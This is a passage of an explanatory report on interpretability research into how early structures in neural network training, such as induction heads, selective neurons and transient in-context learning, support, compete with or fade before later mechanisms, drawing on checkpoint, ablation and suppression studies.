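# Early structures in neural network training that support later mechanisms and then fade

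## What makes an early structure a scaffold

Internal structures that form early in a neural network's training may later break down, have their parts reused, or remain without a function. An early structure is a scaffold if some later mechanism can't form without it but can keep working without it. It resembles the timber frame that masons remove once an arch can stand by itself.

An early structure is a scaffold only if it helps a later mechanism form. A structure may instead appear early because it is easy to learn and fade because something better replaces it, without having helped the replacement and perhaps having delayed it. These cases can look the same on a graph of training, with one curve rising and falling while another rises after it. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* draws a comparison with biology and argues that, without attention to how a system develops, it is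 hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

### Training, checkpoints and circuits

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step the training program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight *w*, how much the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves each weight a little way downhill:

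*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Gradient descent, with a step size set by the learning rate η, uses only the slope of the loss at the current point. A structure that lowers the loss now will therefore tend to grow even if a different one would work better in the long run. This is one reason to expect temporary structures.

Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and use them to measure when a structure appeared and whether it lasted. They can also steer training by adding a term, called a regularizer, to the loss. The network then minimizes *L* + λ*S*, where *L* is the original loss, *S* measures something the researchers want less of, and λ sets how strongly the regularizer counts. A common choice for *S* is the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularization), which is closely related to weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights. If *S* instead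 measures how much of a particular structure the network has, the regularizer suppresses that structure.

Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token's position. Each layer in turn adds information to these vectors. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector there. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the available positions and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values, transforms the result, and adds it to the vector at the query's position. When a head gives most of its weight to one earlier token, researchers say that it attends to that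 token.

A single attention head rarely does anything interesting alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, defines a circuit as a portion of a network's computation made up of components and the connections that carry information between them. Together, these parts carry out one identifiable computation.

### The induction circuit

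The best-known circuit in this field completes repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers. After the token sequence A B C A B, the obvious next token is C, because C followed B earlier. The circuit makes this prediction in two steps.

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position holding C now also carries the information "the token before me was B".
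2. An induction head, in a later layer, works at the final B. Its query matches positions whose preceding token was B, so it attends to C. It then copies C towards the output and makes C a more likely prediction.

The rule applies whatever A, B and C are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorized phrase could help. In ordinary text, the same rule predicts "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

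An induction head in this circuit can find a match only if a previous-token head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it, which is why Olsson and colleagues find no induction heads in single-layer attention-only models. The induction head goes on using that output for as long as the circuit runs, so the previous-token head is not a scaffold in the sense used here.

### In-context and in-weights learning

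Induction heads matter because of their link to in-context learning (ICL), in which a model uses information in its input to do a task, with no change to its weights. For example, a model might see three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth. Researchers measure ICL in two ways. Some put a few worked examples in the input and score the answer. Olsson and colleagues instead measure whether predictions improve as the text goes on, by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. The two measures need not change together, so a claim that ICL has appeared or vanished depends on which one the study used.

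In in-weights learning (IWL), the alternative to in-context learning (ICL), the model answers from associations stored in its weights during training, regardless of the examples in the input. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a hybrid of the two in small transformers. The transformers saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third image. A network using ICL finds the matching character in the input and copies its label, while one using pure IWL recalls the label from training. In the hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the network also recalls the character's label from training, but can pick it only if that label appears somewhere in the input.

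All three strategies can give the same answers on the training data, so telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses inputs unlike those in training. One such test swaps the two labels in the input. A model using ICL then outputs the swapped label, while a model using CIWL outputs the label it learned in training. Such tests showed that ICL can emerge and later disappear as training continues, which is called transience.

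### Two tests for an early structure

The role of an early structure depends on the answers to two separate questions about some later mechanism.

The formation question is whether the later mechanism still forms when researchers keep the early structure from developing. To answer it, they need to compare an ordinary training run with a suppression experiment, a run in which they block the structure. The operation question is whether the later mechanism still works when researchers remove the early structure after the mechanism has formed. To answer this, they use ablation, which means switching off part of a trained network, for instance by setting its output to zero, and seeing what gets worse.

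| Role of the early structure | If researchers suppress it during training, the later mechanism… | If researchers remove it afterwards, the later mechanism… |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | fails to form, or forms late or weakly | keeps working |
| Lasting foundation | fails to form, or forms late or weakly | stops working, or works much less well |
| Competitor | forms sooner or more strongly | keeps working, and may improve |
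| Bystander | forms as usual | keeps working |

A mechanism may also be able to form without the early structure, yet break if the structure was present during training and researchers then remove it. In that case, the network could have learned the mechanism another way, but came to depend on the structure.

An early structure has each of these roles only in relation to a particular later mechanism. The same heads could be a foundation for copying text and a competitor to some other way of using the input. The roles are also matters of degree, since a suppressed mechanism may only be delayed, and a short training run will not show whether it would have appeared later.

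A vestigial circuit is a mechanism that was useful early in training and remains in the network after it is no longer needed. It is not necessarily a scaffold, because the term applies whether or not the circuit helped a later mechanism form. It may only have lowered the loss for a while. In an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that structures that seem important in a language model may be vestigial.

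### Why removal from a finished network is not enough

Ablation takes much less compute than retraining, so most evidence about what a network needs comes from networks that have already finished training. This evidence shows only what the trained network needs to operate. Researchers remove the structure after the later mechanism has formed, so the ablation can't show whether the structure helped it form.

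Tests on a finished network can mislead in either direction. Removing a true scaffold does no damage, so it looks as though it was never needed. Conversely, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) points out that a part can seem essential because it has become entangled with other parts, even though the network could have done without it. The paper studies syntactic attention structure, the specialization of attention heads in linking grammatically related words, and argues that tests on a finished model do not show whether such a component was necessary during learning.

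Barez and colleagues make the same point about induction heads. Switching one off in a final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads and in-context learning arrive together, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, but they class that evidence as correlational. They therefore changed how the circuit could form, altering the attention computation so that information about the previous token was available without a separate head to supply it. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came earlier than usual. Unlike ablation, this experiment addresses whether the circuit's formation caused the ability, though it does so by supplying an ingredient, whereas suppression would block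 one.

This problem came up earlier in research on image classifiers. Many units in these networks are class-selective, meaning they respond much more to one category of image than to the rest. Researchers had switched off such units in trained networks and often found little effect on accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) observes that ablating single units does not show whether networks need to learn selectivity. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty on selectivity to the loss, and concluded that networks do not need selectivity to perform well.

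That answer turned out to depend on timing. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, put both questions to the same structure. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection for 90 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. For each unit they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

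where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Average selectivity shot up in the first epoch. In the early and intermediate layers it then fell back over the next few epochs, though not to zero, while in the last group of layers it stayed high.

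To test whether finished networks need selective units to operate, Ranadive and colleagues switched off units, starting with the most selective. In the early and intermediate layers, this did less harm than switching off units at random. To test whether selectivity matters while a network is forming, they penalized it in those same layers. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but when the same penalty began at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5, the networks did about as well as ordinary ones. Ranadive and colleagues call the selectivity that remains at the end of training a vestige.

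This result is close to the scaffold row of the table, with some reservations. At a twentieth of the main penalty strength, starting early made little difference, which helps to reconcile the result with the earlier finding that networks can manage without selectivity. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks recovered over 20 epochs or more, so early suppression caused a long delay rather than a permanent loss. Increasing selectivity in the early epochs did not help. The penalty reduced overall accuracy, but nobody has identified a specific later mechanism that the selective units helped to build. A strong penalty in the first epoch could also have disturbed training in other ways.

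### Structures that both help and hinder

The parts of a structure can have different roles. Singh and colleagues found that ICL and CIWL share the attention heads in the second layer of their transformers, while the heads in the first layer do different work for each strategy. The shared heads help both strategies develop, but the two compete over the first-layer heads. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

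A case like this does not fit in one row of the table. Suppressing the whole circuit removes both the help and the hindrance, so the result shows only which was larger. If the parts can be separated, we can ask the two questions about each one.

### Two meanings of "scaffold"

Researchers use "scaffold" for nearly opposite things. Here it has the sense that Keskin (2026) gives "acquisition scaffold" in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, which is something that helps a network learn and is mostly dispensable afterwards. Keskin's model is a small simulated network of spiking neurons, with 40 extra neurons that give the input a direct path to the output. The task was learned by 49 of 50 networks with the extra neurons and 35 of 50 without them. Switching them off after training made no difference in 16 of 20 networks, though one fell from 98.9% accuracy to 62.0%.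 The evidence that the extra neurons help learning is weaker than the 49-to-35 comparison suggests, because in a separate experiment all 13 networks that trained without them succeeded. That would happen only about one time in a hundred if the true failure rate were 30%, as in the first experiment. Keskin also built the extra neurons into the network by hand, so training did not produce them.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues use "scaffold" differently from Keskin in *Features have life history. And we should care*, also posted in May 2026. Their "carrier scaffold" is a set of about 50 features (recurring patterns in a model's internal activity) that mostly appear very early in the training of two small language models and persist. Ablating them together in the trained models makes predictions worse, whereas a scaffold in Keskin's sense can be removed once the structure it supports has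 formed. In this report's terms, these features are lasting foundations, although the ablations show only that the trained models rely on them, not that the models could not have formed without them.

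## Language model checkpoints: structures that fade, move or change role

Researchers usually study how structures form in a language model using Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI published with 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints run from the random starting weights to step 143,000. They are closely spaced at first, then come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Anyone can measure or ablate the same attention head at each checkpoint without training anything. The model names give the approximate number of weights, so Pythia-160M has about 160 million. A label such as L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

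### Induction heads that become function vector heads

The best-known candidate for a scaffold in language models is the induction head, one of two mechanisms researchers have proposed to explain in-context learning. The other is the function vector (FV) head, whose output encodes which task the examples in the input demonstrate. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", an FV head's output would represent something like "give the opposite", and later layers would apply it to "big".

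Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2. They gave every head a score for each type. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention the head gave to the token that had followed the same token in the first copy.

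For the FV score, they recorded the head's average output on prompts with ten worked examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and put the recorded average back into the head:

FV score = *p*(right answer | shuffled examples, head's output replaced by its task average) − *p*(right answer | shuffled examples)

A head with a high score can restore the right answer almost regardless of what the examples say.

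The two scores mostly pick out different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are related: a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model. Ablating (switching off) the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that do FV work. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top FV heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy after a few worked examples) about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while sparing the induction heads reduced it much more.

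However, induction heads mattered more than FV heads on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This was true in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference was smaller in larger models. So a fully trained model may hardly need its induction heads for few-shot tasks but still need them to predict ordinary text.

Yin and Steinhardt measured the heads' induction and FV scores at eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Many heads that ended as strong FV heads started with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose, and no head changed from FV to induction.

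The absence of heads that switch from FV to induction adds little to the fact that induction comes first. Average induction scores had already levelled off when FV scores began to climb, so such a head would have had to become an induction head after induction as a whole had stopped growing.

The first of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, a stepping stone to a more complex mechanism that works better and gradually replaces them. This fits the order of events and the small effect of removing pure induction heads at the end of training, but it doesn't explain why some FV heads never had a high induction score.

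They also conjecture that the heads that seem to change perform several functions at once. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if it starts attending to other things as well, its induction score must fall even if it can still do induction. This conjecture is hard to reconcile with the finding that FV heads with low induction scores matter a great deal for few-shot accuracy. If the FV mechanism were partly made of induction, those heads ought to matter less.

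The stepping-stone conjecture is that individual heads pass from one mechanism to the other and that the earlier mechanism helps the later one form. The checkpoints support the first claim, at least for some heads. To test the second, Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training, and later studies have examined it by suppressing copying in billion-parameter models.

Early induction heads can persist in the finished model. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 36-layer model with one that began with four layers and reached the same depth by repeatedly duplicating layers near its middle. They traced the grown model's strong induction heads backwards and found that most descended from heads that were already strong induction heads in the early stages, which duplication had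 copied across the network. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in the grown model than in the ordinary one. The way a model is trained therefore partly determines how much it relies on its early induction heads once finished.

### Heads that take on new work

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at heads changing roles in a much smaller model, a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads. To find out what a head did, they replaced its output with its average output and identified the 1,000 tokens, in a sample of 100,000 texts, whose predictions worsened most. They did this at step 8,500 and again at step 50,000, the end of training.

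At step 8,500, heads 0:1 and 0:4 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) were still helping to predict n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens that occur often enough to be worth memorizing. By the end of training, they were the previous-token heads of the model's induction circuit. Head 0:7 completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" early in training. By the end, these words were no longer on its list, and it mainly helped to close brackets and quotation marks.

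Functions also moved between heads. At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, although it had shown no earlier sign of involvement. Head 0:0 still predicted "ago", but only at the end of a longer word, as in "Santiago".

Wang and colleagues argue that several first-layer heads switched from making predictions directly to passing signals to second-layer heads. Their best evidence concerns 1:5, a second-layer head that closes brackets. They disrupted the signals from the first-layer n-gram heads only where those signals entered 1:5. Late in training, this made predictions worse for nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. They also estimated how much information each head's weights held about simple n-grams, and found that the amount fell in the first layer as the heads changed role. The estimate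 comes from the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity. Nobody knows its true value for a transformer, but Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank heads correctly.

The n-gram stage may have helped or hindered heads 0:1 and 0:4 in becoming previous-token heads. It could have helped because completing a memorized sequence, like acting as a previous-token head, requires attending to the tokens just before the current one. But Wang and colleagues introduce their analysis of the first-layer heads with the idea that new coordination between layers might require "displacing" what the heads had learned about simpler sequences, in which case the memorized n-grams would have been an obstacle.

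The timing doesn't distinguish between these. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads in the same model as strengthening gradually from about step 2,000. At step 8,500 the heads were still partly performing their old role, so the two roles overlapped for thousands of steps.

### The circuit for subject-verb agreement

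"The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though "cabinet" is the noun nearest the verb. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the circuit behind this choice in Pythia-1B and in ten separately trained versions of Pythia-410M. The models learned the task within the first 2% of training. At step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99.0% of sentence pairs right, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures were slightly lower, at 94.8% and 91.7%.

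To find the parts responsible, Yao and colleagues used the agreement gap *G*, the average of log(*p*(right verb) / *p*(wrong verb)). For any part of the network they computed two quantities:

necessity = (*G* − *G*_avg) / *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G*_swap) / (*G* − *G*_other)

*G*_avg is the gap after replacing the part's activity with its average. *G*_swap is the gap after replacing it with the part's activity on the partner sentence, which has "keys" in place of "key". *G*_other is the gap when the whole model is run on the partner sentence, still scored as if the original verb were right. A part has 100% necessity if averaging its activity removes the whole preference, and 100% sufficiency if swapping its activity changes the verb as much as changing the subject would.

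The circuit changed after step 2,000, even though the behaviour hardly did. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 (H7 and H2) at first carried the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, the most important head was L13 H7, and it remained so until the end of training, with L15 H2 as a weaker second route. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000.

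Yao and colleagues then asked which head the important neurons worked through. They changed a neuron's activity, and then changed it again while holding its contribution to a given head fixed. The part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, most of the neurons worked through L15 H7. Later, many worked through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most worked through L13 H7.

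The neurons were much more stable than the heads. At step 18,000, a set of 21 neurons at the subject's position accounted for at least half of the effect by both measures, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. The circuit also shrank in most runs, though not smoothly. In Pythia-1B, this set had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the circuit grew sharply again when the training loss spiked. For the finished Pythia-1B, the researchers pruned the circuit by hand to 18 neurons and one head, and the pruned circuit still had 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency.

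Neurons before layer 13 write into a vector that every later layer can read, so L13 H7 could reuse a signal that was already there for L15 H7. Those neurons are lasting parts of the circuit, and L15 H7 is the candidate scaffold.

Yao and colleagues hypothesize in their conclusion that the diffuse early circuit "serves as a scaffold" for the sparser one, and leave testing this to future work. There is a decent argument that L15 H7 instead delayed its successor. While L15 H7 was already producing the right verb, the loss on these sentences was low, so the gradient would have done little to strengthen a second head that did the same thing.

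*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) traces another circuit through pretraining and reports a similar succession among three heads in layer 7. L7 H4 contributed early, L7 H5 was prominent at step 3,000, and L7 H2 was still contributing at the end. By step 32,000, removing either L7 H4 or L7 H5 improved the task score. A head that helps early can thus hurt performance later, even if the later head did not have to develop after it. This circuit also shrank, from 24 components needed to recover 80% of the model's score at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000.

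Models other than Pythia also reorganize in this way. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies OLMoE and OpenMoE, two models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers ranked the neurons inside each expert by importance. The rankings were similar between neighbouring checkpoints, with median correlations of 0.94 and 0.84, but the correlations between the first and last checkpoints were only 0.34 and 0.45. The neurons changed rank even over intervals when the model sent almost the same share of tokens to each expert.

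### Neurons that form and disappear

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues reported an early case of structures that mostly vanished. They searched Pythia-70M for neurons whose activity alone separates German text from English, and scored them by F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. They found 229 neurons that scored at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most did so around checkpoint 10 and had lost the ability by checkpoint 15.

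Ablating most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language, even though they look like good candidates for temporary structures. They responded to German, but the model made little use of the response. A curve that rises and falls may therefore track something that never contributed to the model's performance, let alone helped a later mechanism to form.

One neuron, number 669 in layer 3, persisted and became important. It already detected German well by checkpoint 13, with an F1 of 0.9. Setting it to its average value for English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

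Around checkpoint 10, the model also learned to complete common German trigrams, or sequences of three tokens. Before checkpoint 30, ablating the German neuron barely changed the loss on these trigrams, but by the end of training, ablating it more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues call the combined circuit a second-order circuit because it joins two circuits that formed separately.

The checkpoints show that the model could predict the trigrams before that ability depended on the neuron, and that the later dependence barely improved its predictions. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference by suppressing the trigram neurons when the text isn't German. They chose trigrams on which the neuron has a large effect, so the result doesn't describe n-grams in general.

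### A rule that loses to a habit

Sometimes a structure fades because a simpler one grows stronger. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested it with openings such as "Sue cried because". The next pronoun should be "she", but "he" is more common in the training text. The model preferred "she" in 94% of such cases by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, even though the training text had not changed. It still preferred "he" after "Tom cried because".

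Li and Sreedhar tracked log *p*(she) − log *p*(he) during training. In the two runs where this measure passed their checks, it fell below zero within 100 steps of the collapse in behaviour. They conclude that a growing general preference for "he" outcompeted the rule. The same rise and fall appears in the smaller Pythia models, but the rule persists in models with 410 million or more weights.

They also changed the training data. In a collection of simple children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, the rule persisted in all nine runs. When they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names, the rule disappeared. Adding supporting examples back to the web text, at up to three times their frequency in the stories, did not restore the rule there.

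A model can develop a general preference for the more common pronoun without any rule about names, so there is no reason to think the rule helped the preference develop.

### Copying before suppression

A mechanism can also keep working while a later one overrides it. The standard example is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

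Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models get worse at choosing between the two names before they get better. They compared the names' logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before turning them into probabilities. Pythia-160M started near chance, fell to 31.7% correct at step 2,000, then recovered to near-perfect accuracy. Its overall loss on ordinary text fell steadily through the same period. Nine other runs of the same model, with a different random seed, data order or starting weights, all fell below chance too, to an average of 27.7%.

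At the bottom of the dip, some attention heads were copying the repeated name to the output. Dahiya and Blondin identified the harmful heads on one set of prompts, then, on other prompts, replaced those heads' outputs with an average over prompts in which no name repeats. This moved the model towards the right name at every size. When the researchers swapped the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

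What the model lacked was a head to counteract the copying. In the finished Pythia-160M, one head, L8 H9, gives 93% of its attention at the final position to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. At the bottom of the dip it gave that position 0.9% of its attention, and a thousand steps later 85%. Dahiya and Blondin took the finished weights of the suppressing head and put them into the same head of the early model, leaving everything else alone:

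| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at the bottom of the dip | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Logit of right name minus repeated name | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change after neutralizing the copying heads | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| Logit difference after transplanting the suppressing head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Share of the gap to the finished model closed by the transplant | 35% | 68% | 41% |

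The transplant suggests that the early network already supplied much of the input the suppressing head needs. *Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract on the same dip, also suggests this. During the dip, a simple classifier could tell from the model's activity whether a name had been repeated, with 99% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier reached about 89% on a model with random weights.

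Other parts of the network changed from harmful to useful. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal vector at the second "John" with one from a prompt without the repetition. In Pythia-160M, this raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the bottom of the dip and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. They found similar reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints, though they don't claim that the same circuit causes all of them.

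Dahiya and Blondin suggest that copying may come first because suppression is useful only once the model has a pathway that makes the repeated name a candidate. The training data might also fix the order without either mechanism needing the other. To tell these explanations apart, they say, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see what happens to suppression. If suppression does need copying, copying would be more like a lasting foundation than a scaffold, because a head that cancels copied names would have nothing to cancel once the copying stopped.

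A circuit's importance can also change late in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures the necessity of the circuit for the same task in OLMo-2-1B, meaning how much the task suffers when the circuit is ablated. Necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens of training until the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after the short closing stage. The circuit was large, made of the top-ranked 30% of components, and this model is sensitive even to the removal of random parts. Still, an ablation on the finished model alone would have missed most of this reliance.

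### Features that stay

By contrast, the features that Stecher and colleagues call a carrier scaffold form early and last. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. These small networks break a model's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers matched features across checkpoints by whether they were active on the same tokens, and counted a feature as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. They found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M, 73% of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59% of which were present by then.

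Removing all the persistent features from the finished models raised the loss by 0.90 nats in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Removing about as many similarly broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57 and 0.14 nats. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap in the smaller model, so the evidence that persistence matters is clearer in the larger one.

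In Pythia-160M, the features without recognizable meanings contributed most to this effect. Stecher and colleagues could give reasonably confident labels to 32 of the 51 features, such as words that open a sentence or introduce a cause. Removing those 32 together had no measurable effect. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken character codes and fragments of text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though with a very wide uncertainty range.

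These persistent features kept responding to the same tokens, but the direction each one added to the model's internal vectors changed greatly after step 1,000. Restoring the directions from step 1,000 in the finished models raised the loss by 0.96 and 0.61 nats, as much as removing the features altogether. By the end of training, 64% of active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger were linked to the persistent ones through overlapping patterns of activity. Stecher and colleagues describe the later features as recruited by the earlier ones, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

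How much fading researchers find also depends on which checkpoints they use. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 24.1% of the features in a set extracted from many checkpoints of Pythia-1B were active early and then decayed. In a set extracted without the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%. The first set showed the decay just as clearly when the researchers counted only later steps, so the decay happened after step 256, but the method missed those features without the earliest checkpoints. Gaps between checkpoints cause a similar problem. Stecher and colleagues used checkpoints from steps 0, 1,000, 10,000 and later, so a structure that formed and disappeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000 would not appear in their data.

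### Why order and location are not enough

If a head has a high induction score at step 1,000 and a high function vector (FV) score at step 100,000, at least three training histories could explain both scores.

- **Dependence.** Induction gave the head a way of finding relevant earlier tokens, which the FV mechanism needed in order to form.
- **Competition.** The head was well placed for FV work from the start, but induction was easier to learn, occupied it first and held the FV mechanism back.
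- **Neither.** Heads in the middle layers are well placed for both jobs, and each job has its own timetable, set by the data and by how hard it is to learn.

All three histories predict the same two scores at the same two checkpoints. More closely spaced checkpoints would show how long the two mechanisms overlapped, but any of the histories could involve a long or short overlap. The repeated order across models doesn't distinguish the histories either. It makes an accident unlikely, but the order would also repeat if the data and the difficulty of the two jobs determined the timing.

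Ablating a head at several checkpoints shows what the model relied on at each stage. Quirke and colleagues used repeated ablation to show that the model learned German trigrams before it came to depend on the German neuron for them. Transplanting weights, as Dahiya and Blondin did, shows whether an early network could already support a later mechanism. But neither method, nor ablation at the end of training, can show whether the early structure helped the later mechanism form, because all three are applied to networks that have already trained with that structure. Yao and colleagues found an early agreement circuit in all 11 of their training runs, so they had no run without one to compare.

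## Swapping and freezing parts in small transformers: why in-context learning appears and then fades

Researchers can train a two-layer transformer many times because each run takes little compute. This lets them block a structure from the first step, freeze part of a network while the rest learns, or give a network some of the weights it had at another point in training. Much of this work is about why in-context learning (ICL) appears during training in some transformers and later fades, even though it still gives the right answers.

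### The discovery that in-context learning can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled query image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the label.

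Earlier researchers had found strong ICL on such data, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps. When Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, ICL peaked and then declined, while the loss on the training data kept falling. This happened at every depth they tried, and when they replaced the images with token vectors from the Llama language models. With more characters to memorize, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually. L2 regularization could apparently prevent the decline.

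Singh and colleagues also found the first signs that ICL and memorization compete. Wider networks, whose vectors hold more numbers, kept ICL for longer. The researchers concluded that the two strategies compete less for space in these larger vectors. Width probably doesn't make ICL easier to learn, since it gave no consistent benefit on data that only ICL could solve, though it did help networks that could only memorize. Competition could explain why ICL fades, but not why it appears at all if the network ends up using another strategy.

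### One task, several strategies

In their 2025 paper *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much smaller network. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers, which in an ordinary transformer process each position separately.

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The researchers rotated and flipped the drawings to make 12,984 characters and used 12,800 of them for training, each with its own fixed label. Every training input consisted of two labelled drawings and a query, which showed one of the same two characters, usually in a different drawing.

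Suppose that during training, character P always has label 24, Q has 25 and R has 7. The table shows one training sequence and one sequence from each of four tests, with the answer each strategy would give. Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), unlike pure in-weights learning (IWL), can recall a label only if it appears in the input.

| | Input | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
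| Training | P 24, Q 25, P ? | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | P 0, Q 1, P ? | 0 | 0 or 1 at random | 0 or 1 at random |
| IWL test | R 7, Q 25, P ? | 7 or 25, both wrong | 7 or 25, both wrong | 24 |
| CIWL test | R 24, Q 25, P ? | 24 or 25 at random | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | P 25, Q 24, P ? | 25 | 24 | 24 |

In every test except the IWL test, the researchers compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the input, so guessing gives 50%. The flip test counts the ICL answer as correct, so a network that relies entirely on ICL scores 100% and one that relies entirely on CIWL scores 0%.

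ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. The flip score peaked early in this period, when ICL dominated, then fell through 50% and ended at zero. By then the network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test. It learned almost no pure IWL. Even after 16 times as much training, it scored only 0.08% on the IWL test, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels. The strategy that replaces ICL in this network therefore still depends on the input, whereas the 2023 paper described the replacement simply as in-weights learning.

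### How one strategy turns into the other

When the network uses ICL, it runs an induction circuit. On the flip sequence P 25, Q 24, P ?, the circuit works like this:

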